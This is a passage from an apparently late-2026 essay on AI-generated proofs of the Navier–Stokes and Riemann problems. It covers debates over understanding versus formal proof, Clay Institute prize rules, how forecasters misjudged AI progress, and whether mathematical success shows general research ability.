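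4. The original map therefore doesn't need five colours, which contradicts the assumption.

Anyone can follow this outline, but nobody can do all the checking in step 3 by hand, and the proof gives little idea of why every case works out. In his essay, Thurston wrote that he thought the resulting controversy came from people wanting to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

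For decades, mathematicians who wanted a proof of the four color theorem that they could understand mostly didn't get one. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list of arrangements to check to 633, but they still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, which removed any remaining doubt that the theorem was correct but didn't explain why it was true either.

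Appel and Haken's proof was still useful, even though nobody really understood why the four-colour theorem was true. Hadwiger's conjecture is a broad generalisation of the theorem from maps to networks, and in 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas proved a new case of it by relying on Appel and Haken's result. They didn't need to know why the theorem was true to use it. Kempe's failed proof, which everyone could follow, had been useful too. Heawood used its main technique to show that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on the same technique. The history therefore supports both those who value a proof for establishing a result and those who value it for the ideas it gives other mathematicians.

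Experts understood AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within weeks, partly because OpenAI released a written paper and the proof used some of Radziwiłł and Dunn's techniques. The experts could look for a few familiar ideas and see how they fitted together. The four-colour proof, by contrast, has no short idea to extract, because much of its difficulty is in the cases themselves.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis seems closer to the quasi-Riemann proof. It's much longer, but little of that length seems necessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages, rather than the 250,000 Alpöge had joked about, and quotes him as saying, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." The much shorter Lean version that followed within days supports this. People can also describe the proof's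 overall strategy. So there's a good chance that they will come to understand it, though it will probably take longer than a few weeks.

The Riemann proof settled a central question as soon as it passed the checks, and that is enough to make it a breakthrough. The medallists are right that much of the value of a great proof usually comes from its ideas, and mathematicians have yet to get most of that value from this one. But the same is true of many human proofs in their first few weeks.

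### Can AI "solve" mathematics?

De Toffoli and Duede reject the idea that AI is now solving mathematics in the way computers are often said to have solved chess and Go. (Strictly, neither game is solved, because nobody knows the result of perfect play.) They think the idea depends on two mistaken assumptions: that AI really did solve a problem, and that mathematics is only about solving problems.

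De Toffoli and Duede distinguish answers from solutions when considering whether AI solved anything. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer works out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, which doesn't help anyone. They accept that OpenAI provided much more than a bare answer about Navier–Stokes, but they think a proof should be both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, discuss and use. In the past the two usually went together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, but AI can.

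De Toffoli and Duede consider it at least as serious a problem when people produce the ideas without a complete logical proof. Their example is Thurston. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that one of his great theorems about three-dimensional spaces risked becoming a "roadblock rather than an inspiration", because he had shared the insight without proving it fully.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, apply the same view to the Riemann hypothesis. They argue that proof is special because it lets you check a theorem for yourself, at least in principle, instead of taking someone else's word for it. A person can rerun the Lean check, but then has to trust the checker and the computer.

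Their definition of a solution has odd consequences. The four-colour problem would arguably have had an answer but no solution for decades after 1976, although mathematicians stopped working on it as an open problem. The status of Navier–Stokes would also have changed during the autumn, because it wasn't clear what people would learn from the proof when De Toffoli and Duede first wrote, but by late November Lei and Ren had found reusable ideas in it. It's more natural to say the agents solved the problem in September and people began to understand the solution later.

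Their other point, that mathematics is about more than solving problems, is much harder to dispute. Even if AI answered every open question, people could still come up with others, so mathematics would never be completely solved.

### What the Clay Mathematics Institute has decided

The institute faces a practical version of the same question when it decides whether to award its prizes. The current version of the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* dates from September 2018. Before the institute will consider a solution, three things must happen:

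- A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute must publish it. The institute can relax some of its requirements for the publication if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
- At least two years must then pass.
- Mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. The institute can look at how much independent researchers discuss the solution in papers and at conferences, and at whether it wins other awards.

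If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The institute can still decide to award nothing and doesn't have to explain why. It must pay special attention to whether the solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and can include those people in the award. For Navier–Stokes, this could matter to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work on forced fluids came before the AI results.

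The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept direct submissions for the prize, and it assumes in its rules that a plausible solution will be "effectively unmissable". OpenAI's statement that it doesn't intend to claim the prize therefore has no formal effect.

The Millennium Prize rules don't mention AI. They allow a prize for "one person", or for several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests they were written with humans in mind. They don't cover cases where a person directed an AI that did most of the mathematics.

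Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture gives some idea of how long this can take. He posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003 and never sent them to a journal. They came to fewer than 70 pages and left out many details. He lectured on the proof in the United States in 2003, and by 2006 three teams had filled in the details in accounts of hundreds of pages each. The institute announced the award in March 2010, more than seven years after the first paper. Perelman declined it, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own. Readers of the Riemann proof have the opposite task to Perelman's readers, because they have to work out what they can remove.

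The Clay Mathematics Institute has published a statement on each of the AI results. In September, it shared in the excitement that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and described its own process as "deliberately unhurried" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). On 4 December, it called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

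That phrase is stronger than the rules, which require general acceptance and rigorous examination but never use the word "understanding". In the December statement, the institute connects acceptance to understanding by referring to "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It has the authority to interpret its rules this way, and if it does, a Lean certificate won't be enough for a prize, even if every mathematician agrees that the theorem is true.

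Under the present rules, no decision on the prize for the Riemann hypothesis is due for at least two years, although some news reports make one sound close. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, cites a BBC report that the organisers are trying to work out whether to award the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era", that discussions were continuing and that "we haven't decided". Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, so the two-year waiting period won't begin until a suitable publication accepts a version of it. Even if a publication had accepted one on the day of the December statement, the earliest possible date for an award would be December 2028.

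| Question | The institute's position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has anyone settled Navier–Stokes? | "Apparently", but it hasn't formally accepted a solution |
| Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis? | It welcomes the announcement of a verified proof and is waiting for people to understand it |
| Will anyone receive either prize? | Undecided |
| Can a result obtained with AI win? | It hasn't said |
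| Will the rules change? | It has announced no change and considers the principles behind them valid |

### Credit for explaining

If mathematicians want understanding, they could reward it more directly. Tao wants them to put less emphasis on who proves a theorem first and more on exposition, refereeing and the slow work of turning results into standard theory. Editors and referees do much of this work as volunteers, and it usually earns less prestige than proving theorems. Tao expects the imbalance to get worse because AI can produce proofs faster than people can digest them. The Erdős problems website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for.

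He warns that readable writing isn't always enough. When people write up a proof, they tend to reveal which parts they found difficult, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. A polished AI text can make the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through papers like it taught him how Bourgain thought.

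Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, proposes giving academic credit for what he calls a "motivated explanation". A proof can begin with a definition and justify it only by what follows, whereas a motivated explanation first shows the reader the problem that the definition solves. The writer may start with a natural idea that is slightly wrong, show where it fails and then repair it. The aim is for readers to feel that they could have found the argument themselves, and to see why anyone would want the theorem.

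The alternating signs in a determinant, for example, can look arbitrary. A motivated explanation might start with the area of a parallelogram and show that multiplying entries together gives the wrong answer unless one product is subtracted from the other. The reader then understands why the minus sign is needed before seeing the formula.

Sanderson admits that nobody will ever write a program like Lean to judge this, so people will have to. He also acknowledges a personal bias, since he explains mathematics for a living, though his career doesn't depend on academic credit. His best example of the current problem is Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. Gowers said that having a Fields Medal made him feel freer to take on that kind of work. Someone looking for a first job would have had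 much less freedom to do so.

Giving credit for explanations would help with results like the Riemann proof, which many people could spend years working to understand. Humans might not remain the only ones doing this work, because AI is already helping to write guides to the proof. But explanations would still be a better target than the number of theorems proved, because an explanation succeeds only if people understand something they didn't before.

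Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit for the proof itself. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) set out a position on 2 June, before most of the famous results. It grew out of a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, has also endorsed it, and says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of research is "human understanding".

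The Leiden group wants credit and responsibility to stay with people. It says mathematicians should disclose which tools they used, look for the earlier work that a result depends on, and take full responsibility for the correctness of the result. The group also suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, and insists that a press release or blog post can't replace peer review.

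This works well when a mathematician uses AI to help with a paper, but less well for Claude's August paper on the zeta function, which has no human author. Jarred Sumner, who prompted Claude, isn't a mathematician and couldn't reasonably take responsibility for the argument. The Leiden group would still credit the mathematicians whose work Claude combined, but those mathematicians didn't write the paper and can't answer for its mistakes. Under Tao's rule, publication would have to wait until someone involved could explain the proof to experts. That person would deserve credit for understanding the proof, but calling them its discoverer would be misleading.

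## What did forecasters expect, and how should a question about AI breakthroughs be worded?

The Riemann hypothesis has a formal proof, and most forecasters were badly wrong about when AI would solve a Millennium problem. A forecaster who made that mistake could still be right about when the Clay Mathematics Institute would award the prize, because the institute may take years to accept the proof.

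### What people expected

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 250 of them estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. Together they gave AI an even chance of being able to do so within 27 years, or by about 2050. The forecast for proving theorems that a top journal would publish was 22 years. Respondents estimated when one of the best-funded labs could do such a task within a year if it chose to, so they didn't have to predict whether any lab would try.

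Katja Grace, who has led this survey four times according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, ran it again in 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the new median for a Millennium-type problem as about 2054. That is four years later than in the previous survey, although DeepMind's systems had won an Olympiad silver medal in between. (The two figures may come from different calculations.)

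The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter gave at least 50% and the least optimistic quarter gave 10% or less. The survey closed in mid-September 2025, less than a year before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

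Forecasting websites had asked about AI and the Millennium problems for years. On Metaculus, which combines forecasts from volunteers, users answered *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, which isinlor (2020) opened in August, and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The second question also requires a refereed journal to publish the result. On Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, traders bet on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of June 2025.

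| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the next solution come from AI? (Metaculus) | December 2024 | 40% | It did |
| The same | November 2025 | 38% | It did |
| When will an AI do it independently, with a journal publishing the proof? (Metaculus) | January 2025 | December 2033 | No journal yet |
| The same | July 2025 | July 2036 | No journal yet |
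| The same | June 2026 | December 2035 | No journal yet |
| Will AI do it by June 2025? (Manifold) | Before the deadline | 1% | It didn't |
| Will AI do it before 2030? (Manifold) | July 2025 | 31% | It did, if nobody insists on formal acceptance |

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast date for an independent AI became two years later. During that time, AI won Olympiad gold medals and disproved the unit distance conjecture. But no more than 17 people had answered, so one or two of them could have changed the median.

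Company leaders came much closer. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. It was solved about two months later than he predicted, by OpenAI rather than DeepMind. In an interview excerpted in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, who founded the AI company Harmonic, guessed that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. Both happened in 2026.

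The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute took the opposite view in June 2025, saying we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. A month later Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd now counts Schmidt's forecast among the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics.

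### Todd's scoring

On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months mostly took six to 18 months.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most predictions. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

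Progress beat expectations elsewhere as well:

- Todd expected a score of 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.
- Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate. It did so in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.

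Some forecasts were accurate. Todd and most others expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters in that survey were predicting only one year ahead, and they still underestimated AI's score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

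Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, had similar results over a shorter period. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and in July several systems got perfect scores. She gave a 20% chance that AI would write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how she decided in August that this had happened, but then became unsure. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the papers. Across all her forecasts, she estimates that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

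### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives several reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

Another mistake was to treat every percentage point as equally hard to gain. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. You can see this by converting scores to odds. The best models scored 2% on FrontierMath in November 2024, or odds of 1 to 49. By the end of 2025 they scored 40.7%, or roughly 2 to 3, so the odds had grown about 34-fold in just over a year. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have been in the high 80s by September 2026, not far below the actual 94%. But the forecast depends heavily on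 the starting point. OpenAI had reported about 24% for o3 in December 2024, and a trend that starts there gives only about 55% for the same date.

LEAP's panellists also disagreed about whether language models could do this kind of work. Many of those who gave low probabilities argued that a Millennium problem needed deep new concepts, and that AI would need an entirely new architecture to find them. Those who gave high probabilities mostly thought that better language models would be enough, especially with tools like Lean and help from people, which describes the events of 2026 quite accurately.

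Other forecasters relied on how rarely anyone had solved these problems. In May 2025 traders gave a 41% chance on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, which asks whether anyone will publish a proof that Clay recognises before 2030. One trader, YuxiLiu, counted about 500 years of combined waiting time across the seven problems and one solution. With six problems left and seven years to go, that gives 6 × 7/500, or about 8%. Another trader pointed out that this works only if mathematics doesn't progress. The estimate also assumes that the solvers stay the same, which turned out to be the bigger mistake.

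A related error was to treat the problems as independent. One trader on Manifold's *Will at least 4 of the 7 Millennium Problems be solved*, which has a 2040 deadline, gave Navier–Stokes about a 30% chance and each of the others about 5%. Multiplying these gives a 1.5% chance of solving both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. People and AI solved both within 11 weeks. An AI that can solve one famous problem is much more likely to solve another, so the chance of solving both was higher than the product.

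### How hindsight distorts the comparison

Looking back from 2026 makes forecasters seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress more than they did. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve no until 2040. So nearly all the long-range questions that have already resolved are ones where something happened early, while the forecasts that will turn out too optimistic are still unresolved.

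People also tend to pick mathematics as the example, and it is the field where AI has most exceeded expectations. In August, Cotra's forecasts about organising events and making videos were roughly on track, and AI was far from being able to plan a wedding by itself. She notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

The missed forecasts aren't independent evidence either. FrontierMath scores, company revenue and results on the Millennium problems all depended on whether the fast progress of 2024 would continue, so someone who was wrong about that would have been wrong about all three. Similarly, a company leader who always predicts rapid progress will look wise after any year in which progress was rapid.

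These effects explain only part of the error. Forecasters predicted FrontierMath scores for a fixed date, so early resolution can't explain how low their predictions were.

### Scoring a single forecast

The Brier score is a common way to measure how far off a forecast was. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. The table shows scores for the question "Will AI solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2026?"

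| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Average score if the true chance was 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the answer is yes, a forecaster who said 40% gets a much better Brier score than one who said 5%. That doesn't prove 40% was the more sensible forecast at the time. If the true chance was 20%, the 5% forecast would have done slightly better on average, and a 20% forecast would have done best. Forecasters like the Brier score because people get their best average score by giving the probability they actually believe. Telling who is good at forecasting takes many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

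### Did AI solve a Millennium problem in 2026?

The score also depends on someone deciding that the answer is yes. Suppose the one-line question had no resolution criteria.

The forced singularity should count, because OpenAI proved version C, one of Clay's official versions of the problem. But some rules would make this hard to decide. In June 2026 traders were betting on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, which requires "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI's result is both a positive proof of version C and a counterexample to the idea that fluids always stay smooth. The unforced result from November is also a breakdown, so it would be hard to classify for the same reason.

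A formal proof without a paper, like the one for the Riemann hypothesis, should also count, because the question is only whether AI solved the problem. Stricter questions exclude such a proof for now. For example, Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires a refereed journal to publish the solution. Traders put the probability at 35% in July 2025.

The hardest issue in wording a question is how much human guidance to allow. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's agents but didn't contribute as subject experts. Alpöge, by contrast, supplied two of the ideas behind the Riemann proof. Under the rules of one Manifold question, "a human cannot provide any part of the solution", which would exclude the Riemann proof but probably not Navier–Stokes.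 Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* is more concerned with brute force. It would count a correct answer to a simple prompt, but not a proof like that of the four-colour theorem.

The question is whether AI solved the problem, so the answer doesn't depend on whether Clay has paid the prize. Navier–Stokes alone makes the answer yes. The Riemann hypothesis also counts if "AI" includes an AI working with a mathematician.

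| Possible rule | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI's agents) | Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof exists | Yes | Yes |
| The proof isn't a counterexample | Disputable | Yes |
| No person supplied any of the mathematics | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No |
| A refereed journal has published it | Not yet | Not yet |
| Clay has awarded the prize | No | No |

Forecasters don't always take account of such differences. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts the date of a preprint, and traders gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the date of the refereed paper, which normally comes later. Its traders gave the same years a 55% chance, although the stricter rule should have made the probability lower. Each question had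 only about 50 traders, so neither forecast deserves much weight. Even careful surveys are sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for respondents who had to name years and 34 years away for those who had to name probabilities.

### Why the prize comes years later

In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who helps to run LEAP, explains that LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when Clay says it is solved. Clay waits at least two years after publication, so a yes by the end of 2027 required a solution published by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance of a yes by 2027 at 2%. For 2030 he put it at 40%, twice the panel's median, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement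 seriously.

If Clay follows its rules, Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, but it would have scored 0.9604 on a question about the proof itself. The median expert's 10% would score 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The 7% forecast that Todd calls woefully off was probably an answer to the same LEAP question, in which case it will probably score very well.

Traders on Solflare's market seem to have paid less attention to the rules. In June 2026 they gave a 13% chance that Clay would award a prize before 2028. An award by then would also have required a solution published by the end of 2025, and nobody had a credible candidate.

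The same delay affects questions with longer deadlines. If a journal publishes a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis in June 2029, Clay can't award the prize before June 2031. A question about an award by the end of 2030 would resolve no, even though Lean had accepted the proof more than four years earlier. Perelman's award came more than seven years after his first paper. At that pace, the Riemann award would come in 2034.

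### The odds for the remaining problems

The published odds on the four open problems seem to date from before the Riemann proof, and most don't give separate odds for each problem. Manifold's question on whether four of the seven problems will be solved by 2040 now needs only one more solution to resolve yes. Before the 2026 results, one trader in Manifold's discussion gave P versus NP almost no chance of being solved by 2040, put Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer below 50% and thought Yang–Mills unlikely, though AI has since solved half of Yang–Mills.

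AI may have solved the easier problems first, so the others may not follow at the rate of two in 11 weeks. But the 5% that another trader gave each of them now looks far too low. Scientific American reported that Scott Aaronson is 97 or 98% confident that P doesn't equal NP, but that isn't a forecast of when anyone will prove it.

### Three questions for the years ahead

The questions that are easiest to resolve may not measure how good AI is at mathematics. In January 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, which is about the journal *Annals of Mathematics*, was May 2030. A list of authors is easy to check, but if journals follow the Leiden Declaration and reserve authorship for people, a program might never be listed, however good AI becomes.

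Better questions need more rules. Here is one about solving problems:

*By 31 December 2028, will an AI system settle P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture or the Yang–Mills problem without mathematical help from people?*

- The result must be one that Clay's official description accepts as a full solution. Special cases don't count, and neither does half of Yang–Mills.
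- The developer must release a formal proof that uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes at least two independent kernels. Three specialists with no ties to the developer must confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's problem.
- The developer must publish every message that people sent to the system. They may choose the problem, provide computing power, pass on the system's own ideas and tell it to keep going. They may not suggest a method, a lemma or a paper to read.
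- The proof must be public by the deadline, but the checks can take another six months. Nobody needs to publish it in a journal or receive a prize.

Under such rules, the Navier–Stokes result would pass if OpenAI released its staff's messages and they matched its account. The Riemann proof would fail because Alpöge contributed ideas. Claude's August result on the zeta function would probably meet the rule about human help, since Sumner mostly told Claude to continue, but the result didn't settle a problem on Clay's list.

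A second question tests digestion:

*By 31 December 2028, will mathematicians be able to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without relying on a computer?*

The question resolves yes if someone has published a complete written proof of at most 500 pages, not counting results already in refereed journals. Three number theorists who have never worked for Anthropic must state publicly that they have read all of it and found no gap. At least one of them must also have taught the whole argument in a recorded course. The course requirement, like Tao's proposed rule about talks, is there because a person can approve each line of a proof without being able to explain it.

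The last question is about whether AI can supply ideas that people want to use:

*By 31 December 2030, will mathematicians have adopted a definition or conjecture that an AI system proposed?*

An idea counts only if the system's records show that no person suggested it. At least ten papers in refereed journals, from at least five research groups with no ties to the developer, must then prove a main theorem about it. The number ten is arbitrary, but a fixed number is easier to apply than a word like "influential". The deadline is later than for the other two questions because refereeing alone often takes more than a year.

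## Does success in mathematics show that AI can do research in general?

All three of those questions are about mathematics, but many people care about the answers mainly because of what they suggest about other fields. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Research mathematics demands deep reasoning.
2. AI now does research mathematics at the highest level.
3. So AI can do other kinds of research too, or soon will.

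Research on AI gets the most attention because an AI that could do it might help build a better AI, which could then build an even better one. People call this recursive self-improvement.

### Are the premises true?

AI clearly proves theorems at the highest level, but research mathematics also includes explaining proofs and asking good questions.

Mathematics demands deep reasoning, but success in it shows that AI can do research in general only if reasoning is most of what other research requires. A mathematician can often work out an answer from what people already know, while a biologist often needs facts that nobody has recorded yet. To get them, someone has to run an experiment, wait for the cells to grow, and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or comes from a contaminated sample. Better reasoning helps with choosing and interpreting the experiment, but it doesn't make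 the cells grow faster.

Success in mathematics is much better evidence of general ability than success in chess was, though it doesn't show how much of that ability carries over to other research. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, until Deep Blue won with methods that were useless for almost anything else. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, however, was a general-purpose one, and people use GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, for many kinds of work.

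### The advantage of a cheap check

Sceptics point out that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding correct answers on an enormous number of problems, and agents can search for a solution by trying many approaches and discarding the ones that fail. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that this kind of training is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

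The fastest checker went through the entire Riemann proof in just over three minutes. A large drug trial might take three years, about 500,000 times as long.

Experiments are also noisy, whereas checking a proof in Lean gives the same result every time. Suppose one drug helps 50% of patients and another helps 51%. Even with 20,000 patients on each drug, a trial would miss the difference about half the time by the usual statistical standard.

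AI can do very well in an experimental science when people have already done the experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over decades. It then tested the program on shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. Few scientific questions have that much data. The 2026 results closest to physics, on Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, are proofs about equations, so they had the same advantage as the rest of mathematics.

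But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's model wrote its unit distance proof in ordinary prose, and people checked it. Fewer than half of the papers in the October release came with a formal proof of the main result, yet OpenAI had to withdraw only three in the first days. The models must often have been able to check an argument correctly without Lean.

On the other hand, AI's weaknesses within mathematics are what the sceptics would predict. There is least evidence that AI does well at producing explanations, definitions and questions, which no program can score.

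### The cost of working without one

If a specialist had to spend a week checking each of the roughly 4,000 attempts behind OpenAI's October release, the checking would take one person more than 80 years and cost far more than the AI did. If every attempt also needed a $50,000 experiment, the experiments would cost another $200 million.

People also make mistakes when they check answers. Suppose 360 of the 4,000 answers are right, and a reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The reviewer would accept 342 right answers and 364 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong. A second reviewer who was equally good and made unrelated mistakes would cut the accepted answers to about 325 right and 36 wrong, but would add to the cost. In practice, reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

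Something like this happened when DeepMind's Aletheia reviewed its own answers to Erdős questions, since most of the answers it approved were wrong.

A laboratory can't discard failed experiments as easily as OpenAI discarded most of its agents' work on Navier–Stokes. To do research that can't be checked automatically, AI will have to succeed in a larger share of its attempts or get better at rejecting bad ideas before anyone tests them, a skill scientists call research taste.

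### Is AI improving at work that is hard to check?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones, though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. In their own project, CRUX, agents attempt long, messy tasks, including open-ended research on AI. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers the agents produced. The paper reporting this result dates from July, and companies have released stronger models since.

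The evaluation group METR found a similar weakness in November. METR is known for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new AI evaluations that METR could use, but according to Newsroom America, the staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

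Benjamin Todd, who scored the AI forecasts, replies that being worse at something isn't the same as improving slowly. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He thinks the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that models carry over some of what they learn from easier ones. His examples include:

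- **Philosophical arguments.** Experts scored more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and models tried to give the same scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.
- **Research taste.** Models design experiments to improve an AI system, and do better if they reach the same performance with less computing. Progress on this test sped up around the start of 2026.
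- **Legal work.** GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in one realistic set in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI improves only at mathematics and coding. But somebody had to make each task measurable first. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, a program can easily compare a model's scores with theirs. It's much harder to measure whether a model can come up with an argument that changes experts' minds.

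*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a broader test of the same name, which uses real paid freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. An AI succeeds on a project if its work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

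In terms of odds, that is a 27-fold improvement in 13 months, compared with 34-fold on FrontierMath up to the end of 2025. The periods differ, and odds are very sensitive to low starting scores, but AI's progress on freelance work doesn't look much slower than its earlier progress in mathematics.

AI still does much worse on freelance work than on mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, so a model that could answer seven of the ten research-level questions in First Proof failed at nearly four out of five freelance jobs. Freelance work also differs from research, because a client says what they want and people can compare the result with a professional's version. A score of 100% would show that AI could do a lot of skilled work that can't be checked automatically, but not that it could discover anything new.

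### AI research on AI

Research on AI falls between mathematics and biology. A training experiment can take days of expensive computing, but it runs on a computer and usually ends in a score. Todd thinks the results of searching for more efficient learning algorithms can probably be checked. If so, AI could become very good at improving AI before it is much good at running a laboratory.

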